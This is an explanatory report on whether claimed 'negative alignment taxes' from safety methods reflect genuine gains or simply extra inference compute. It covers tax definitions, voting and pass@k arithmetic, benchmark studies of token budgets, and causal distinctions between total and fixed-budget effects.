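# Controlling for extra inference compute when safety methods claim capability gains

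## What an alignment tax is, and what it means to call one negative

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the lost performance or the extra computation, effort or time that comes from making an AI system safer or better aligned with what people want from it. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* page defines it as the additional cost relative to unaligned AI. The idea that safety reduces performance is older than language models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces it to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers trained them to resist attacks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the tax in language models, in 2021.

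Some developers of safety methods report that their model became safer and also scored higher on tests of ability. This is called a negative alignment tax. Whether a result qualifies depends on what the researchers compared the model with, and that comparison is easy to get wrong when the safety method also makes the model do more computation.

### Tokens, traces and baselines

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Processing each token takes computation, so the number of tokens roughly measures inference compute, the computation used when a trained model answers a question. Inference compute doesn't include the computation used for training. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and this working is called the reasoning trace or, in many papers, the chain of thought.

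The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a reasoning trace answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning system used more computation, considering a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly answering "coffee bean". According to the report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from extra inference compute and post-training, and less from making models larger.

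A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A baseline is what a new method has to beat, usually the same model without the method.

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 maths problems, with and without a sentence in the prompt that asks it to consider possible harms before it solves each one. In this invented example, the baseline is the model without the added sentence, which solves 60 problems and writes 500 tokens on each. With the sentence, the model solves 63 and writes 800 tokens on each, so the score rises by three points and the token count by 60%.

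One such method is *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which trains reasoning models to begin their trace with the words "Let's think about safety first" when a request is harmful. The paper also tests a version without training, which inserts those words at the start of the trace for maths and science problems as well as harmful requests.

### The tax as a difference between two scores

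Recent papers mostly write the tax as a subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, take a score Φ on a general evaluation suite and define

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training).

A loss of ability gives a positive number and a gain gives a negative one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define a quantity J, the expected score of a model's responses to harmless reasoning problems, and then cut the difference off at zero:

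tax = max(0, J(before) − J(after)).

With the cut-off, the tax is zero for a model that improves and can never be negative. The 2025 survey on trustworthiness goes further, defining the safety tax as a loss that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably" bring. That definition seems to assume the answer to a question that experiments ought to settle. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, argues for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that the loss is unavoidable.

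Neither formula has a term for compute. In the maths example, the tax is 60 − 63 = −3 points, and it would still be −3 if the added sentence had made the model write 8,000 tokens per problem. The definition from *SAVeR²* takes the expectation over whatever responses the model produces, so if safety training lengthens those responses, J includes any benefit from the extra length. Leaving out compute matters because response length affects scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found substantial gains from larger token budgets, though the size of the gains varied sharply between benchmarks.

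Alignment is not the only influence on the scores in these formulas. Sun, Zhang and colleagues list other possible contributors to the tax, including data curation, the calibration of refusals and the sensitivity of benchmarks. They do not list response length, although they note that safety measures applied at the time of use add delay. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines safety cost as the usefulness a model loses on harmless queries compared with the unaligned model, and warns that a model may do badly in some language simply because it was always weak there. Researchers have to separate out such causes before they attribute a cost to alignment, and they should do the same before they attribute a gain to it.

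Training in *SAVeR²* mixes safety data with maths and coding problems, so if the trained model is better at maths than the original, the maths problems may be the reason. When analysing single training steps, Sun, Liu and colleagues therefore compare the joint update with an update on the reasoning data alone. The difference is the effect of the safety data. Their headline definition instead compares the finished model with the original.

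The sign of an alignment tax also depends on the benchmark. Jeung and colleagues put their safety phrase at the start of an 8-billion-parameter model's trace, without training the model. Accuracy rose from 44.4% to 52.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which is a negative tax. It fell from 90.4% to 80.6% on MATH500, a set of maths problems, which is a positive tax. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model lost about half a point. With the phrase, a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.3% on AIME24, a 30-problem maths competition, which is one more problem solved. Computing the tax requires only the scores, but Jeung and colleagues also reported inference time. It was similar to the base model's or lower, so longer running time is not an obvious explanation for the rises.

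### The tax as extra compute

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a measure that accounts for compute. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) first separates three kinds of tax. A performance tax is a drop in ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time and payments to the people who give feedback. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as its parent model, GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a pre-trained model well enough to release it. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike thought three months would be enough by the time he wrote.

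He then suggests expressing the performance tax in compute. Let the unaligned model reach score Z on some capability and the aligned model only a lower score. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to get back to Z, the tax is T%. In symbols,

T = 100 × (compute of aligned model at score Z ÷ compute of unaligned model at score Z − 1).

This is the compute-equivalent tax. Its appeal for Leike was that it translates into money more directly than benchmark points do.

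He gives two examples, both using best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and some scoring procedure keeps the best one. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2 to match the unaligned model, it writes two answers where one used to be enough, and the tax is 100%. If it needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, Leike multiplies four by 10% and arrives at 40%. A reader of the post pointed out that this cannot be right. On 90% of tasks the model still writes one answer and on 10% it writes four, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per task, and the tax is 30%. Leike's sum counts all four answers as extra, though the unaligned model would have written one of them anyway. Applied to the best-of-2 case, the same sum would have given 200%. (Both examples also leave out the cost of the scoring procedure, and the second assumes that someone knows in advance which tasks need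 the extra attempts.)

The slip concerns how much compute the baseline would have used anyway, and the maths example depends on the same question. With the prompt about harms, the model solved 63 problems at 800 tokens each. Suppose the baseline would also have solved 63 if allowed 700 tokens each. The safety prompt then uses about 14% more compute (800 ÷ 700 ≈ 1.14) to reach that score, and the tax is positive. If the baseline would have needed 1,000 tokens each to solve 63, the prompt uses 20% less compute and the tax is negative. The score difference is −3 in both cases. To distinguish them, the researcher needs baseline scores at other token budgets, in addition to the original measurements of 60 at 500 tokens and 63 at 800.

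In 2022, Leike noted that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, and that the tax on general usability had been strongly negative because it is hard to get useful work out of a raw pre-trained model. People rating responses to typical prompts preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Compute per token grows roughly with the number of parameters, so GPT-3 used far more of it, and extra compute can't plausibly explain InstructGPT's gain. But the gain was in how much people liked the responses, and it came from training the model to follow instructions. Leike added that the strongly negative figure did not account for content restrictions and other safety measures, which might carry a tax of their own.

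### The 2024 case for a negative tax

In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, Berg and colleagues (2024) used such observations to make an argument about strategy. They began with their own survey of over one hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed with avoiding alignment research that might advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. The alignment tax is usually placed on a scale from "No Tax", the best case, to "Max Tax", where a system loses all of its performance by being aligned. Berg and colleagues proposed that the best case is below zero, where a system is more capable because of its alignment properties.

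Berg and colleagues' main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF made models less toxic and better at tasks and conversation. Every leading laboratory adopted it, which they attribute more to competition than to worry about catastrophe. They quote a 2022 Anthropic paper reporting that alignment training improved its large models but made those below about 10 billion parameters less capable. They also cite o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, instead of only the final answer, improves both capability and safety.

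The o1 example is weaker than Berg and colleagues suggest. One commenter observed that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that o1's training rewarded individual steps. o1 also writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, so comparing it with earlier models mixes the effect of the training method with that of a large increase in inference compute. Berg and colleagues themselves note that capability now grows with compute at inference as well as in training.

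The argument matters because an alignment tax affects whether developers adopt a safety method. Leike reasoned that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, since customers can easily switch to a less aligned competitor. He made an exception for AI systems that do alignment research. If that work costs 1% of the price of developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% raises it only to 11%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise predicts that developers will adopt safety techniques more readily when the tax is low, counting both lost capability and the difficulty of implementation. According to the EA Forum page, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between finding ways to pay the tax and finding ways to reduce it. A truly negative tax would make the first unnecessary, since a company with no interest in safety would use the method for profit. Berg and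 colleagues imagine a technique that removes existential risk and that no developer of advanced AI could do without. They call the idea speculative and warn against passing off ordinary capability gains as safety work.

This depends on where the gain comes from. If the prompt about harms helps only because it makes the model write 300 more tokens, a competitor can get the same three points by letting the model work longer on the maths, and has no reason to keep the part about harms.

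### Objections from the comments

One commenter criticized the post using the example of an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before acting. A developer can have the agent consider the action's ethics, its cost and chance of success, or all of these. Thinking things through may well make the agent more capable, but that gain should be credited to the general technique, not to its use for safety. Checking the ethical consequences as well as the practical ones takes slightly longer than checking the practical ones alone, so the safety part has a small positive tax. The commenter suspected the same of RLHF, because capability would probably not suffer, and might improve, if the people giving feedback rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harmlessness.

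A later post by the same writer, *system 2 alignment*, expands on the idea. It argues that developers will build review and deliberation into agents anyway, to avoid expensive mistakes, and can then use them for safety with almost no extra development effort and little compute. Its example is OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which taught models when to refuse using the training method that had made o1 good at reasoning.

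Berg and colleagues replied that some techniques inherently improve both capability and alignment, and named RLHF as the clearest case. They have a point about usefulness to developers, but they did not supply the missing comparison. The commenter's baseline is the same technique without the safety content. For the maths prompt, that would be a sentence asking the model to consider something else before it starts. A gain that came only from pausing to think would disappear against that baseline.

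Another commenter argued that a laboratory pays a positive tax if it could have bought more capability by spending its money elsewhere, even if its alignment work did raise capability. Berg and colleagues answered that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest route to a capability. That is possible, but a higher score alone does not support it, because the claim is about cost per unit of gain.

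A third criticism concerned what "capable" means. Berg and colleagues had pointed out that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base version, the model before alignment training. A commenter replied that usefulness and alignment are nearly the same measurement here, because a model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned. On this view, the base model may already have had much of the ability but not shown it reliably.

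The comment *Here are some different things you might have clustered as "alignment tax"* raises the broadest objection, which concerns what a gain would prove. It distinguishes the average effect of alignment work on how useful AI is from whether safe transformative AI is harder to build than dangerous transformative AI. Alignment research could make AI more useful on average while the dangerous version remained easier to build, and the commenter thought it much too hasty to call that situation optimistic. Berg and colleagues conceded the distinction but maintained that techniques which improve both would still be worth having, because they would draw ambitious developers towards the safer route.

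### What a safety method changes

Most of these disputes are about what the researcher changed between the two measurements. A safety method can simultaneously change the content of what the model reads or writes, the amount of compute it uses, and the format of the prompt and the answer. The prompt about harms adds content by instructing the model to consider who might get hurt. It also adds compute, 300 tokens per problem in the invented figures, some of which may be used to consider harms and some to do more careful algebra. If the researcher also rewrites the prompt to ask for the final answer on its own line, the scoring program may start to recognise correct answers that it used to miss. Any of these three changes could produce the rise from 60 to 63.

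The content of a reasoning trace and the amount of compute it uses are also hard to change separately. Jeung and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with the same settings, each with a different opening for its trace. All three openings were about safety and only a few words long. The model scored 84.0% on MATH500 with "Let's think about safety first", 47.6% with a declaration that the request was harmful, and 75.8% with a refusal to answer for safety reasons. The two lower-scoring openings tended to make the model stop reasoning early, so changing the content also changed the amount of compute.

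## How much extra inference compute raises scores by itself

A safety method can add inference compute by lengthening a single attempt (serial scaling), as the invented prompt about harms did. It can also have the model attempt the problem several times and combine the results (parallel scaling).

By 2024, researchers knew that extra inference compute raises scores. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and returning the most common one. In 2024, Snell and colleagues argued that extra inference compute could improve a model more than extra parameters, and Brown and colleagues studied how scores grow with repeated sampling. The models in those papers are long out of date, so current estimates of the effect have to come from newer measurements.

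### Voting over several attempts

Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model picks the right one with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With an odd number of attempts n, the majority is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts are right. At p = 0.6, one attempt gives 60%. Three attempts give 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8%, and five give 68.3%. A safety method that replaced one answer with a vote over three could therefore gain almost five points without its safety content doing anything.

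Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. If the model is right 40% of the time on a question, a majority vote over three attempts is right only 35.2% of the time. A benchmark score is an average over questions, so voting can lower it even when it is above 50%. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half scores 60%. Voting over three attempts moves the two halves to 97.2% and 21.6%, which lowers the score to 59.4%. With unlimited attempts, it would fall to 50%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as voters are added, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that factors the voters share push their accuracy below one half.

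A common way to describe shared errors is to convert n correlated votes into a smaller number of independent ones:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two voters. By this formula, a thousand votes with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent votes. Real correlations can be much higher. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) combined trading calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, whose average accuracy was close to 60%. Independent errors would have given the majority an accuracy of 64.9%, but it managed 59.9%. The correlation was 0.96, which made three voters worth 1.03. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no screening tasks. In their mathematical model, shared errors leave majority voting with an error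 rate that no number of extra voters can remove.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common, and it can win with well under half the votes. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) derives a lower bound on its chance of winning:

P(right answer wins) ≥ 1 − Σ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²).

Here N is the number of attempts, p₁ is the probability of the right answer on each attempt, and the sum runs over the wrong answers, each with probability pₖ < p₁. Suppose a model gets a maths problem right 40% of the time, and the other 60% is spread evenly over twelve wrong answers. After 30 attempts, the right answer wins the vote with a probability of at least 92%. If a single wrong answer has a probability of 50% instead, more attempts make the right answer less likely to win.

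Tempting wrong answers seem common on multiple-choice tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

These votes mostly combined different models, but safety methods often sample the same model repeatedly. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested that case on legal documents. Voting over three identical calls to one model changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points across four models, though on only 30 test items. The 4.8 points from the formula are not a safe default, because voting can add much more on open-ended maths and nothing where a model repeats its mistakes.

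### Counting a success if any attempt is right

Some papers report pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is right. For independent attempts with the same accuracy,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 0.6, pass@3 is 93.6% and pass@5 is 99.0%, compared with 64.8% and 68.3% for a majority vote over the same attempts. Random guessing among four options would reach 94% at pass@10. Pass@k makes sense for tasks where something can pick out the right attempt, such as a test suite for code. For other tasks, it gives the score the model could have reached with a perfect judge. On the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could tell which one without the answer key.

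*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports results from a competition with 50 olympiad-level maths problems. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem up to eight times, and a weighted vote chose the answer. It solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. The organisers' figure for the same model was about 45.5 at pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is correct. The extra attempts may explain some of the difference, but Nitarach attributes it to problems where a more common wrong answer outvotes the right one.

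Voting over more attempts can also lower the score. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 problems with eight attempts but solved 26 with 32 attempts. The competition had a five-hour limit, so each of the 32 attempts had less time.

### Making one attempt longer

To measure the effect of length, researchers need a way to make the same model write more or less. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed one in 2025, called budget forcing. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how it works with a reasoning model called s1-32B. If the model exceeds its token limit, the software inserts the marker that ends its thinking, and the model moves on to its answer. If the model stops too early, the software removes that marker and appends "Wait", which usually gets the model to continue. s1-32B scored higher on reasoning tests as its thinking time increased.

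According to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), Zeng and colleagues later tried the same technique, repeatedly prompting reasoning models with "Wait" or "Alternatively", but accuracy often fell. At best, it rose at first and then fluctuated. The models used most of the extra length to revise what they had already written.

Cutting a reasoning trace short can lower scores far more than extending it raises them. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks such as adding, sorting and finding a median. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, normally wrote about 2,850 tokens and scored 84.1%, but it scored only 30.2% when limited to 1,024 tokens. Its rate of following instructions also fell from 93% to 45%, so it probably often ran out of tokens before it could write its answer in the required form.

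The same study varied the "reasoning effort" setting that OpenAI provides for some models. GPT-5-nano scored 52% at minimal effort, 93% at low, 94% at medium and 96% at high, so almost all of the gain came from moving from minimal to low effort. (The token counts fall from 66 to 15 per answer as effort rises, presumably because they leave out the model's hidden reasoning.) If an evaluation runs its baseline at minimal effort or under a tight token limit, and the safety method lets the model reason for longer, the extra reasoning alone could produce a very large gain.

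### The UK AI Security Institute study

The broadest measurements come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, published in June 2026 by McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. They then added existing data from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. The models came out between April 2025 and April 2026.

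Each model attempted each task five times in each condition, with a cap of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. When a model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised its earlier steps and continued from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the software ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. In the no-feedback condition, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the feedback condition, it received either a verdict on whether the answer was right or the number of points earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The cybersecurity data came only from runs with feedback.

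The table gives the average gains on the five main benchmarks in percentage points, except for HealthBench's budget gain, which is in the benchmark's own points. The last three columns measure overlapping things, so they shouldn't be added together.

| Benchmark | Typical budget → cap (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from submitting again | Gain from ten short runs instead of one long run (pass@10) |
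|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 → 5M | +11.9 ± 10.4 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level maths) | 1M → 10M | +11.7 ± 11.0 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3M → 10M | +1.3 ± 1.0 | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M → 30M | +0.3 ± 0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench, hard subset (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10M | +0.3 ± 0.4 | +14.2 | +28.3 |

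The budgets grew by different factors. On Humanity's Last Exam the cap was 78 times the typical budget, while on TerminalBench it was only 1.4 times. TerminalBench's small gain is therefore weak evidence that compute doesn't matter there, and all six models were still improving at the cap. All ten models on the cybersecurity challenges were also still improving at their cap of 50 million tokens. HealthBench is a much clearer case of a flat benchmark, because a 625-fold increase barely changed the score.

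McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate the typical budgets for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, whose leaderboards limit time or turns instead of tokens. Of the 61 published sources they checked across the benchmarks, 42 gave no token limit, so readers can't tell how much compute produced those scores.

The gains in the table are larger than a user who receives one final answer would see. On HealthBench, a run received the score of its best submission, and on the other benchmarks it counted as a success if any submission was right. The gains therefore reflect both longer work and more tries. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Feedback also helped. The larger budget added 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam with feedback and 8.3 ± 7.5 without it. Safety methods don't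 normally tell the model whether its answer is right, so the 8.3-point gain is more relevant to them.

In the last column, ten runs split the token budget of a single run. The total compute was the same, so the gains came from starting afresh and from counting a success in any run. On HealthBench, where more tokens barely changed the score, the difference was 28 points. A researcher could match token budgets exactly and still produce a large false gain by counting the best attempt in one arm and a single attempt in the other.

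Some of those 28 points may also be grading noise. A language model graded HealthBench, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they are as often too high as too low. That works for an average, but a rule that accepts any success out of ten selects for grades that are too high. Humanity's Last Exam has less of this problem, since its grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect submissions in a check.

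Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. They solved tasks that older models could not, and solved them more consistently. Newer models also gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the cybersecurity challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but the gain had little relation to release date on the other three benchmarks the researchers analysed this way. Splitting the budget into ten runs helped newer models less than older ones on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems in ten short runs than in one long one, even though pass@10 counts a problem as solved if any run succeeds. An estimate of the compute effect from an older model may therefore be too low for a method that lengthens the reasoning and too high for one that samples repeatedly.

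### Where longer reasoning does little or does harm

Turning on reasoning can raise scores by very different amounts on different benchmarks. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested five models that work with images, with reasoning off and on. Reasoning added between 0.4 and 1.2 points on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, and roughly 10 to 27 points on MathVerse, a benchmark of maths problems with figures.

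Caldarella and colleagues also forced the models to answer after each step of their reasoning, to see whether they had been right earlier. On AI2D, the models reached the right answer but then ended on a wrong one for about 4–8% of questions. Stopping each trace at its first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten points on average across the benchmarks. That gain is an upper limit that no real system could rely on, because finding the stopping point requires the answer key. Scoring this way also resembles pass@k, since a question counts as correct if any of its partial traces leads to the right answer.

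Srivastava and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions trained to write long reasoning traces. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored 78.9% on the simple arithmetic tasks, using 379 tokens per answer. Phi-4-reasoning used 16 times as many tokens and scored 6.7 points lower, at 72.2%. The reasoning version of the smaller Phi-4-mini used 10.9 times as many tokens as the ordinary version and scored about 15 points higher. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B, which the paper presents as another matched pair, are from different model generations and differ in much more than the length of their reasoning.

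Even the Phi-4 result isn't good evidence that length itself does harm, because the two versions had different training. Within Phi-4-reasoning, longer answers went with higher accuracy. When Srivastava and colleagues asked it to be concise, it used 3,457 tokens instead of 6,066 and scored 70.9%. A stricter prompt brought it down to 2,235 tokens and 68.3%. The extra tokens seem to have helped this model somewhat, while something else about its training made it worse at arithmetic than Phi-4. (The prompts also changed the instructions, so this comparison isn't perfectly clean either.)

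*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks built so that more reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given irrelevant statistics or computer code, and asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. With irrelevant statistics, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when there were five distractions, while OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable.

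Opus 4's decline is more convincing than R1's because it appeared both when the researchers set the reasoning budget and when they let the model choose its own length. R1's decline appeared only in the second setting, where they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. A model that is already confused may write more, so a long wrong answer doesn't show that the length caused the mistake. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that wrong answers often have longer traces than right ones, but the same caution applies. The survey also describes accuracy as often rising with length up to a point and then falling.

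In another of Gema and colleagues' tasks, the model predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, which predicted grades well, and more on sleep and stress, which did not. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely fixed this. The researchers found no comparable decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so their tasks are better evidence that inverse scaling can happen than that it is common. They tested models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

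### How large a false safety gain could be

Most safety methods add far less compute than the 78-fold increase on Humanity's Last Exam, so a gain per doubling is more useful. Assuming that each doubling between the typical budget and the cap adds the same number of points, a rough calculation from the AI Security Institute's no-feedback results gives a gain per doubling of about 3.4 points on FrontierMath, 2.9 on TerminalBench, 1.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro and practically nothing on HealthBench. The first two figures are especially uncertain because FrontierMath had only 12 problems and the TerminalBench figure is extrapolated from a 37% increase to a doubling.

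The invented prompt about harms increased tokens by 60%, or about two-thirds of a doubling. That increase would account for 2.3 points of the three-point gain at the FrontierMath rate, but none of it at the HealthBench rate, in which case the researcher would need another explanation.

These rates apply to models that already have large budgets. With smaller budgets, the false gain can be much bigger. A method that switches on reasoning the baseline didn't have could add 10 to 27 points on visual maths problems, but only about one point on questions about diagrams. Simple questions can also be confounded if the baseline has too little room to answer them. On simple arithmetic, moving from minimal to low effort added 41 points for GPT-5-nano, and lifting a tight token limit restored 54 points for Qwen3-32B.

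When a method samples several answers, the score gain depends as much on the rule for choosing among them as on the benchmark. A vote over three attempts might add about five points on two-answer questions if errors were independent, but nothing if the model keeps making the same mistake. Giving credit if any attempt succeeds could add about 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench, even at the same total number of tokens.

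On tasks with distracting information, failing to control for extra compute can instead make a safety method look worse than it is. If longer reasoning lowers a model's score by 10 points and the safety content raises it by 4, the researcher will measure a loss of 6 and report an alignment tax.

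## Whether extra tokens are a confound or part of how the method works

When a safety prompt makes a model write more and score higher, a researcher can treat the extra tokens as something to control for or as part of what the prompt does. The choice depends on what the researcher wants to know, and causal inference has terms for the distinction.

### Confounders and mediators

A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two can move together even if neither affects the other. Suppose a company switches on its safety prompt only for customers with hard questions. Scores will be lower with the prompt than without it because the questions are harder. A mediator is a variable that the cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome.

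In the invented maths example, the researcher chose which runs included the prompt about harms, so the token count can't have influenced that choice. The prompt raised the count from 500 to 800 tokens per problem, and the longer working may have raised the score, which would make the extra tokens a mediator rather than a confound.

Extra compute that the researcher adds separately is a confound. For example, the runs with the prompt might also have a higher token limit, or have reasoning switched on while the baseline has it off. The prompt didn't cause those differences, so the researcher should give both arms the same settings.

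Controlling for a mediator changes which effect is estimated. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives an example in which X raises Y by 0.35 directly and by another 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 through a mediator Z, for a whole effect of 0.48. A regression that includes Z returns only 0.35, which is the effect of X when Z is held fixed, not the full effect of changing X. Likewise, controlling for tokens estimates a safety method's effect with token use held fixed, which leaves out any gain that comes through the extra tokens.

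### Three quantities

Let S be 1 when the safety method is on and 0 when it is off, let B be the number of tokens the model uses, and let Y be the score. E means an average, and do(...) means that the researcher sets a value instead of picking out cases where it happened to occur. The total effect is

E[Y | do(S=1)] − E[Y | do(S=0)].

This leaves the model free to write as much as it likes in both arms. For the prompt about harms it is 63 − 60 = 3 points, which is the alignment tax with its sign reversed. The fixed-budget effect sets the tokens as well:

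E[Y | do(S=1, B=b)] − E[Y | do(S=0, B=b)].

Statisticians call the fixed-budget effect a controlled direct effect, and *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines it in the same notation. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats the treatment and the mediator as two factors an experimenter can manipulate, so measuring the effect requires rerunning the baseline at b tokens. If the baseline solves 62 problems when it writes 800 tokens on each, the fixed-budget effect at 800 is one point. Each value of b has its own fixed-budget effect.

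The gain over the best alternative compares the method with whatever else the same compute could have bought:

E[Y | do(S=1)] − maxₐ E[Y | do(S=0, A=a)].

Here a ranges over ways to use the same amount of compute without the safety method, such as a longer trace, a vote over several short answers, or fewer tokens from a bigger model. If a vote would have solved 64 problems, the gain over the best alternative is −1, although the total effect is +3 and the fixed-budget effect is +1. The result depends on which alternatives the researcher thought of, and a short list makes the method look better. Picking the best alternative by its score on the test questions makes the method look worse, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. The researcher should pick it using separate questions.

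*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients, who then take aspirin, which also affects the disease. A health authority needs the total effect to learn how much the drug benefits people with their existing aspirin habits. It needs the drug's effect with and without aspirin to decide whether doctors should encourage aspirin during treatment.

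A buyer comparing two AI products wants to know the total effect, alongside the price and the delay, because each product's usual behavior, including how much it writes, is part of the purchase. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between choosing a system to use, where the actual cost in dollars matters, and finding out scientifically what caused an improvement, where it makes sense to hold compute equal. A researcher who wants to know whether thinking about harms improves a model's algebra needs the fixed-budget effect.

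A developer deciding where to use compute needs to know how much a method gains over the best alternative. Kapoor and colleagues compared published agents for writing code with a simple strategy that called the model up to five times, with more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the simple strategy's accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best agent. One of the agents cost over 50 times as much as the simple strategy. The models are old, but the developers of those agents could have run the same comparison at the time. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no agent paper that included it.

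### The case for reporting only the total effect

People use a model with the safety method on, extra tokens included. If the method gets the model to work longer where this helps, it has done something useful, and subtracting the benefit seems unreasonable. Nobody subtracts it from the scores of reasoning models. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study of models told to reason in particular languages, similarly counts any change in length or strategy, and any failure to obey, as part of an instruction's effect, because all of these would occur in use.

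Fixing the budget can also create conditions that nobody would choose. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with its reasoning mode on and off. With a limit of 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together, it scored 56.9% with reasoning and 93.1% without, mainly because it often ran out of tokens before answering. At 2,048 tokens the two modes were level. The fixed-budget effect of reasoning is thus −36 points or zero, depending on a limit that the researcher chose, while the total effect doesn't depend on such a choice.

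Critics reply that the baseline could have been given the same tokens. Kapoor and colleagues point out that accuracy alone can't identify progress, because "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying" also raise it. The objection is strongest against claims of a negative alignment tax, which credit the capability gain to safety.

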